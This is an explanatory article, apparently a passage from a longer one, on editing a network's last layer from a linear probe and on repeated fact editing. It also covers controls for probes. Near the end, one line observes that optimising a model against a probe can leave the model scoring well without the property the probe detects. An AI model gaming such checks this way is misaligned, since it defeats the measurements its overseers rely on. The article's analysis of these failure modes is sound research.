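| Output Vector Editing, up to 20 changes | 2.05 | 53.34 | 0.0023 | 0.55 |
| REVS | 32.02 | 4.06 | 0.0001 | 0.20 |

With up to 20 changes, more than half of the same-target predictions failed, but benchmark scores barely moved. Running only the benchmarks would have made the edit look almost harmless. The controls may understate the damage, because Hakimi and colleagues selected texts where the unedited model was most confident in the target token, and confident predictions tend to have large margins.

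The comparison came out differently on Llama2-7B, where Output Vector Editing with up to five changes damaged 4.28 percent of the same-target predictions and REVS damaged 12.38 percent. REVS also lost 4.1 to 8.8 points on the benchmarks. Some REVS settings did not suit Llama2's smaller vocabulary, but REVS still lost 2.8 to 7.2 points with adjusted settings.

### How edits accumulate

At the last layer, the effects of separate edits add up exactly. After N edits, an input's logits have changed by D₁h + D₂h + … + D_Nh. If each edit moves a margin by 0.1 in a random direction, 100 edits will typically move it by about 1. If they all move it in the same direction, they will move it by 10. The edits can therefore change an input's answer together even if none of them would alone. *KLOD* (2026) similarly suggests that in fact editing, small shifts in the probabilities of other tokens may build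 up until they damage other answers.

Hakimi and colleagues applied 100 of their edits to OLMo-7B one after another without restoring the weights. With up to five changes per passage, no benchmark had fallen by more than 2.2 points after 50 edits, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, had risen by 1.3 from 16.6. After 100 edits, perplexity had risen by an average of 52.9, and accuracy had fallen by 14.8 points on sentence completion and 15.3 on factual questions.

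These averages come from three runs that used the same 100 passages in different orders, and perplexity rose by 1.5, 49.5 and 107.7. The method chooses each edit based on the already edited model, so the order affects which edits it makes. Last-layer edits computed from the original W would add up to the same total change in any order.

REVS was steadier, raising perplexity by 1.2 to 2.6, but it left 26 percent of the passages recoverable, compared with 3.7 percent for Output Vector Editing. REVS made many more individual changes, yet their combined length was only 3.3, compared with 13.8 for Output Vector Editing, so the number of changes is a poor guide to an edit's size.

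### What repeated fact edits have damaged

Most of the evidence on long series of edits comes from fact editing. Those edits are in earlier layers, so the results cannot be used to predict the damage from a last-layer edit, but they do show which tests miss damage.

Early results were bad, as in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). Fang and colleagues found that Llama-3 8B had lost nearly all its ability on six general language tests after 2,000 edits with older methods, including ROME and MEMIT. With AlphaEdit, it kept its original scores after 3,000 edits.

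*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed most of AlphaEdit's results and extended the tests. On CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts, 2,000 edits lowered Llama-3 8B's score on closely related facts from 89.5 to 69.0 percent and GPT-J's from 83.4 to 75.7 percent. AlphaEdit's guarantee does not rule out these drops, because it covers only the sampled facts, and only up to the eigenvalue cut-off. On a second dataset, scores on unrelated questions did not fall.

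After 5,000 edits, all four models that Suresh and Hariharan tested had lost most of the edited facts. By 10,000 edits, Llama-3 8B's score on MMLU had dropped from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. The model had also become worse at distinguishing requests it should refuse from harmless ones that sound dangerous. GPT-J's edit success rose from 48 percent at 5,000 edits to 98 percent at 10,000, but Suresh and Hariharan could not say whether the recovery was real. They also found that edited models wrote incoherent text, but they could not determine whether the edits or a fault in the code caused it.

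AlphaEdit failed almost completely on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Gemma-2 has a normalisation step just after the feed-forward layer, so the edit may not have the linear effect that the method assumes. A last-layer edit doesn't have this problem, because the final normalisation comes before W.

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, found that after 1,000 edits, three of five combinations of model and method scored no better than chance on MMLU. The usual checks missed this damage, since every edited fact was still in place and the standard test of unrelated facts showed no problem.

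MMLU can miss damage too. Anand measured how strongly a model prefers its own remembered answer to a different answer stated in a passage, a preference that should vary with the fact. After 1,000 cautious LoRA edits, Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score was unchanged to four decimal places, but the spread of this preference across unedited facts had shrunk by 36 percent. MEMIT reduced MMLU only from 62.75 to 60.5 percent, but it did slightly more harm on this measure than random weight changes that cut MMLU to 37.25 percent.

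Other 2026 results disagree about how quickly the damage appears:

- *ManiEdit* (2026) reports that two rival methods, AnyEdit and RECT, brought Qwen2.5-7B to almost zero on three language tasks after only 100 edits, while its own method stayed within 1 to 2 percent of the original after 500.
- *FisherEdit* (2026) reports noticeable losses from AlphaEdit and RECT on programming and science questions. With its own method, perplexity rose only from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000.
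- *MedKIT* (2026), which tests medical knowledge, found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit damaged related facts and general abilities. Methods that store new facts in a separate memory mostly left related facts intact.
- *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found little harm. In two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, average scores on six tasks stayed within 0.5 and 1.8 points of the originals.

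The first two papers compare their own methods with rival ones, so the rivals' settings may not have been the best. MedKIT's result is most relevant to choosing between writing a probe into W and running it alongside the network, because a separate component can be applied only to selected inputs.

Unless the model also uses W elsewhere, a last-layer edit does not change the hidden states for a given text. Any loss must then come from how W maps those states to outputs, which makes it easier to predict and undo. The loss can still be severe. When Garcia retrained the output rows, counting accuracy in chat format fell by nearly half.

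### Models that share W with the input

In models that also use W for their input vectors, an edit D to W changes the hidden states too. If h becomes h′, the new logits are (W + D)h′, so a margin check on the old hidden states is no longer valid. If D changes only a few rows, h changes only when a token corresponding to one of those rows appears in the prompt or in the reply so far. If D changes every row, it can affect every text.

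In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to edit Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which shares its matrix in this way, so that its solutions to differential equations would match reference answers more closely. In one run, the agent changed only two rows (3,072 weights), for tokens used in writing formulas. The similarity score rose from 0.461 to 0.571 on one type of equation and from 0.363 to 0.886 on another.

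The edit mostly changed the notation. The share of correct solutions fell from 88 to 84 percent on the first type (two problems out of 50) and rose from 92 to 100 percent on the second (four out of 50). Koltcov and colleagues attribute the effect to the logits of the edited tokens, but the experiment does not separate this from the effect of changing the input vectors. These results suggest that a small edit to a shared matrix need not ruin a model, but they don't show what a full replacement would do.

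Storing a separate output matrix for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B would avoid the problem, but it would add about 233 million weights (151,936 × 1,536) and make the model 15 percent larger.

### Edits that sharpen or flatten every output

As with VeLPIC's vectors, multiplying all the last-layer weights and biases by the same positive number makes every output more or less confident without changing any top answer. The change therefore shows up in divergence but not in top-answer accuracy. For the earlier pair of logits, 2.2 and 2.0, multiplying by 10 gives a divergence of 0.34, hundreds of times the average that Hakimi and colleagues measured on random texts.

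In a language model that draws tokens at random, sharpening has the same effect as lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is. This can raise or lower a test score without repairing anything inside the model. An engineer can rule out this explanation for a changed score by comparing the edited model with the original at several temperatures.

In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to improve two smaller models by changing their weights directly, without gradient training. Their instructions barred changes to the input embedding, the output layer and the final normalisation, as well as any edit that only multiplies a whole matrix by a constant. They explained that "global knobs", which make all outputs sharper or flatter, "are not what we are looking for", because they wanted repairs to specific faults. They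 did not give shared embeddings as a reason or present evidence that output-layer edits do more harm, so the ban is little evidence of how risky such edits are.

In one of these searches, GPT-6 Astra protected chosen tokens instead of chosen inputs. The smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, often got stuck rechecking its work, and the edit was meant to make the word "Wait" less likely. It changed a feed-forward layer to add a vector at right angles to the output directions for digits, arithmetic signs and words such as "Therefore", so it had no direct effect on those tokens' scores apart from the rescaling in the final normalisation. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 5.0 points. A second search protected a shorter list of tokens and gained 27.3 points, and a third protected none and gained 29.5. The edits also differed in other ways, so these figures cannot establish whether the protection reduced the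 gains, or by how much.

Hu and colleagues also found that, on 1,152 practice questions, the unprotected edit corrected 377 wrong answers and made 19 right ones wrong. It improved some scores outside mathematics too, including gains of 12.2 points on a test of following instructions and 20.1 points on science problems.

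## When the probe is misleading

A probe's accuracy comes partly from the network's hidden states and partly from the labels and fitting rule its builder chose. Copying the probe into the last layer transfers the accuracy from both sources, so a successful edit doesn't show that the network had already learned the better answers. The same doubt applies to KAPPA's "knowledge probe", because it was trained on correct answers and fine-tuning on those same answers worked better.

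### Probes on untrained networks

An untrained network has random weights, so its own answers are no better than guessing. Ketha and Ramaswamy saved a copy of each network before training and found that MASC was already well above chance on it, even with corrupted labels. Random weights tend to give similar images similar hidden states, so two pictures of a 3 are usually closer together than a 3 and a 7. Random label errors also largely cancel out, because an untrained network's hidden states cannot depend on the labels.

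Beating the network's own output is therefore a weak test. In Ketha and Ramaswamy's earlier paper, MASC on an untrained network generally beat the fully trained network's output at corruption degrees above 20 percent. The MLP on MNIST at 80 percent corruption had seemed one of the strongest cases for hidden generalisation, with MASC 51 points ahead of the network. But MASC did even better on the untrained MLP, so that gap is not evidence that training left anything useful in the hidden states.

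This was one of the four cases in the March 2026 paper where MASC did better on the untrained network. The earlier paper lists slightly different exceptions, so the gap in some of these cases may be small.

The evidence for VeLPIC, the probe used in the edit, is stronger, with only one such case. But this comparison used each network's best layer, while the edit must use the last hidden state, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the edit's gain depended on training. When Ketha and Ramaswamy built MASC from true labels instead, at least one layer of every trained network beat its untrained counterpart, so memorisation evidently had not erased everything useful that training added.

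Probes on language models need the same control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared probes on BERT, a language model, with probes on 100 copies whose weights had been randomly reset. At predicting parts of speech, only the probes on BERT's middle layers were statistically significantly better than those on the random copies.

In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), probes for comparing numbers scored 0.86 to 0.89 on an untrained language model. The tests held out pairs of numbers, but the individual numbers also appeared in other pairs, so the probe could probably learn a value for each number from its token. Probes fitted to shuffled labels stayed below 0.56 on these tasks, so a shuffled-label control alone would have missed the problem.

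### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the random-label control that Barez and colleagues describe. Its probes used the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

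| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with weights of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes look equally good on the real tags, but the largest could have reached much of its accuracy by memorising. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points).

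Control tasks have critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects that the random tags don't resemble real language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same tag in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5 percent on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. Ranked by this gap, called selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other tests. The paper therefore questions whether accuracy on a control task comes from the probe alone.

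The method needs some adaptation for image classifiers. A word can appear in both the training and test sentences, but each test image is new, so no probe could predict its random label better than chance, and control accuracy would be about 10 percent with ten classes. A more informative version would draw new random labels after the network is trained and measure how many the probe can fit on the training images.

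Ketha and Ramaswamy similarly built MASC from corrupted labels on networks trained with clean ones. Their figures imply that at 80 percent corruption, MASC at its best layer reproduced nearly all of the corrupted label set for the MLP on CIFAR-10, but only about 29 percent of it for the MLP on MNIST, where 28 percent of the labels were still true. How much MASC memorises thus ranges from almost everything to almost nothing. Memorised labels cannot explain high accuracy on new images, but they can make a probe's accuracy on its own training images meaningless.

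### The same corrupted data

Ketha and Ramaswamy dispute the suggestion that the probe supplies the knowledge. They argue that the network could have given the better answers all along, because VeLPIC uses only the corrupted data on which the network trained. They also take the successful transfer as a sign that the probe's effectiveness is not the main explanation.

The first part of this reply is convincing. The calculation uses no true labels, and the edited network has the same design as the original, so some setting of its weights does produce the better answers. The second part is weaker, because an engineer could also copy VeLPIC's vectors into an untrained network, which would immediately match VeLPIC's accuracy without having learned anything.

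The fitting rule probably contributes too, as VeLPIC's lead over logistic regression suggests. Only a comparison with untrained networks can separate the rule's contribution from that of features learned in training. This distinction matters for the claim that memorised networks contain hidden generalisation, but not for someone who only wants a better classifier.

### Probes that rely on an accidental cue

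A misleading cue shared by most of a class does not cancel out the way random label errors tend to. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) explain why linear probes tend to rely on such cues in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*.

Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and the hidden states have an average of zero. If a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, logistic regression with a very weak penalty on its weights approaches the maximum-margin classifier. This is the shortest vector w that satisfies

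yᵢ(w·hᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

Let λ_k be the variance of the hidden states along their k-th principal direction, and let w_k be the part of w along it. The typical influence of that direction on the score is v_k = w_k√λ_k, and the squared length of w is

‖w‖² = Σ v_k²/λ_k

A direction with high variance can influence the score with a small weight. If the background of a photograph has a variance of 25 and the shape of the bird has a variance of 1, the background needs a squared weight only 1/25 as large to have the same influence. When the background predicts most training labels, the classifier relies on it and uses other features to fit the exceptions. An ordinary penalty on the squared weights also favors high-variance directions.

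*Whitening* removes the bias towards some directions by transforming the hidden states so that every direction has a variance of 1 and the coordinates are uncorrelated. The penalty on a classifier is then Σ v_k², which weights all directions equally. Standardising each coordinate separately is not enough, because the coordinates can remain correlated.

Holstege and colleagues first tested this on simulated data. A misleading feature matched the label in 90 percent of 1,000 training examples but only 50 percent of the test examples. With whitening, logistic regression was almost perfectly accurate as long as there were fewer noise features than training examples.

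They then fitted logistic regression to the last hidden states of networks trained on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, with equal class weights and no group labels. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 13.5 points higher with whitening than with no preprocessing, and 23.6 points higher than with standardising. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. The misleading cue in MultiNLI is a negation word, which may not correspond to a high-variance direction and may sometimes be useful for the task.

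Whitening also improved deep feature reweighting on Waterbirds, but not significantly on the other two datasets. Whitening doesn't need the balanced held-out groups that explain most of the gains from last-layer retraining, but it assumes that high-variance features are the misleading ones. It can also amplify noise when the hidden state has about as many coordinates as there are training examples. Holstege and colleagues used a corrected estimate of the variances to limit this.

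A probe trained on whitened hidden states can still be copied into the last layer. If whitening turns h into A(h − m), where m is the average hidden state, and the probe's score is v·A(h − m) + c, then the row to copy is Aᵀv and the bias is c − (Aᵀv)·m.

Holstege and colleagues did not test VeLPIC, but it may be vulnerable too, because it uses the direction in which a class's hidden states have the largest sum of squares. Nearly all the waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set appear on water. If water strongly affects the hidden state, the "waterbird" vector will include it, and adding more images with the same imbalance will not remove it.

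An edit based on such a probe copies the probe's mistakes into the network. If the probe classifies a gull on land as a landbird, the edited network does too, even if the original network classified the gull correctly. Average accuracy can hide this damage. Suppose 5 percent of the test images belong to the small groups, and the edit lowers accuracy on them by 40 points while raising it by 3 points on the rest. Average accuracy then rises by 0.85 points.

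### Decodable but unused information

A probe can also be right about what a hidden state contains when the network does not use the direction the probe found. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, studied this in six language models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They showed the models a row of identical items and asked how many there were. For counts that the models could usually get right, linear probes explained at least 94 percent of the variation in the held-out counts at every layer tested.

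Dai and Fan then changed the hidden state at the prompt's final token along the probe's direction, so that the probe would give a different count. The models' answers almost never changed. The exceptions came from the last two layers tested in one model, where extreme edits sometimes produced a single fixed answer unrelated to the intended count. The edits were large enough to matter. In one model, a change of 20 counts moved the hidden state more than half the distance between genuine states 20 counts apart.

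Replacing the entire final-layer state with one from another prompt changed the first token of the answer to match that prompt in all 20 trials for each model. Resetting the probe's coordinate to its old value afterwards made no difference, and transferring that coordinate alone never changed the answer to match. The coordinate accounts for only 3 to 9 percent of the squared difference between two states, so the answer must depend on something in the rest of the state.

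In three of the models, shifting count information at all the item positions, about midway through the network, did change the answer, so these models did not ignore the count altogether. The probe at the final token detected a trace of the count that the output did not depend on. Similarly, in the HeadEdit experiments, a probe could predict behaviour from random directions, even though edits along those directions barely changed that behaviour.

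Steering along a probe's direction can therefore fail because later layers correct for the change or because the output rows are nearly perpendicular to the direction. Both problems have already come up in language models.

Replacing the last layer avoids both problems, because the new rows can give weight to the direction that had zero weight in the old ones. For example, let the first coordinate of h be the count, and let the old rows be (0, 2) for "3" and (0, 1) for "7", without biases. At h = (3, 2), the logits are 4 and 2. Steering the first coordinate to 7 leaves the logits unchanged, so the answer is still "3".

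The earlier formula for a counting probe gives the new rows (3, 0) and (7, 0), with biases of −4.5 and −24.5. At (3, 2), the new logits are 4.5 and −3.5, so the answer is "3". At (7, 2), they are 16.5 and 24.5, so the answer is "7".

The new weight rows can still be inaccurate. In Dai and Fan's models, the share of counts the probe got exactly right after rounding was 20 to 50 percentage points lower at the last layer tested than at the first. Just beyond the length at which a model usually stopped counting correctly, the last-layer probe's estimate fell by 0.33 to 1.69 for every item added. A last layer built from that probe would give smaller answers when there were more items to count.

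### Losing the independent check

Before an edit, a person can compare the probe's predictions with the network's. If they differ on an unlabelled image, at least one is wrong, and the person can look at the image. In the earlier example, the probe corrected 300 of the network's errors on 1,000 images and introduced 50 new ones, so their predictions differed on at least 350 images.

After the edit, the probe and the network agree on all 1,000 images, but the 50 new errors remain. Their agreement is no longer evidence that an answer is right, because the network now computes the probe's answer.

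Keeping the old last-layer weights restores part of the check, because one extra matrix multiplication gives the original network's answer for comparison. But both answers depend on the same hidden state, so they can share errors from earlier layers.

Optimising a model against a probe can make the probe uninformative, because the model may come to score well without having the property the probe was meant to detect.

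### Practical checks

The most important check uses a held-out set with true labels that played no part in building the probe or choosing its settings. To estimate the change in accuracy, an engineer needs to label only images where the old and new answers differ, because accuracy can't change on the rest. Suppose the answers differ on 600 of 10,000 images, and the engineer labels a random 200 of those. If the new answer is right on 120 and the old one on 50, the estimated gain is (120 − 50)/200 × 6 percent, or 2.1 percentage points. The engineer should also compare the results by class and by any suspected cue, such as the background.

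Fitting the same kind of probe to an untrained network of the same design shows how much of the probe's accuracy is available without training the network. The comparison should use the same labels and the last hidden state, with several sets of random weights. If the probe does equally well on the untrained network, the edit may still be useful, but a simple classifier on the raw input might work too.

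*Represented but misread* (2026) used similar baselines for probes that detect who wrote a text, comparing the probes with classifiers that used only surface features, such as short sequences of letters, sentence length and punctuation. It also held out all the texts from certain sources, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising a source from its training data.

A second probe can replace some of the lost independent check. An engineer should fit it to different labelled examples, preferably at another layer, and should not use it to choose or adjust the edit. The engineer can then check the answers on which this probe and the edited network disagree.

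In their earlier paper, Ketha and Ramaswamy also warn that retraining a model on a probe's labels without safeguards may reinforce biases or spread systematic labelling errors. In one case, their own relabelling experiment nearly doubled the number of wrong labels. They recommend careful validation, uncertainty thresholds and human oversight.

The warning is about retraining, but a last-layer edit passes the probe's answers to the output even more directly than retraining does. After a VeLPIC edit, the engineer should also calibrate the network's probabilities before setting an uncertainty threshold.
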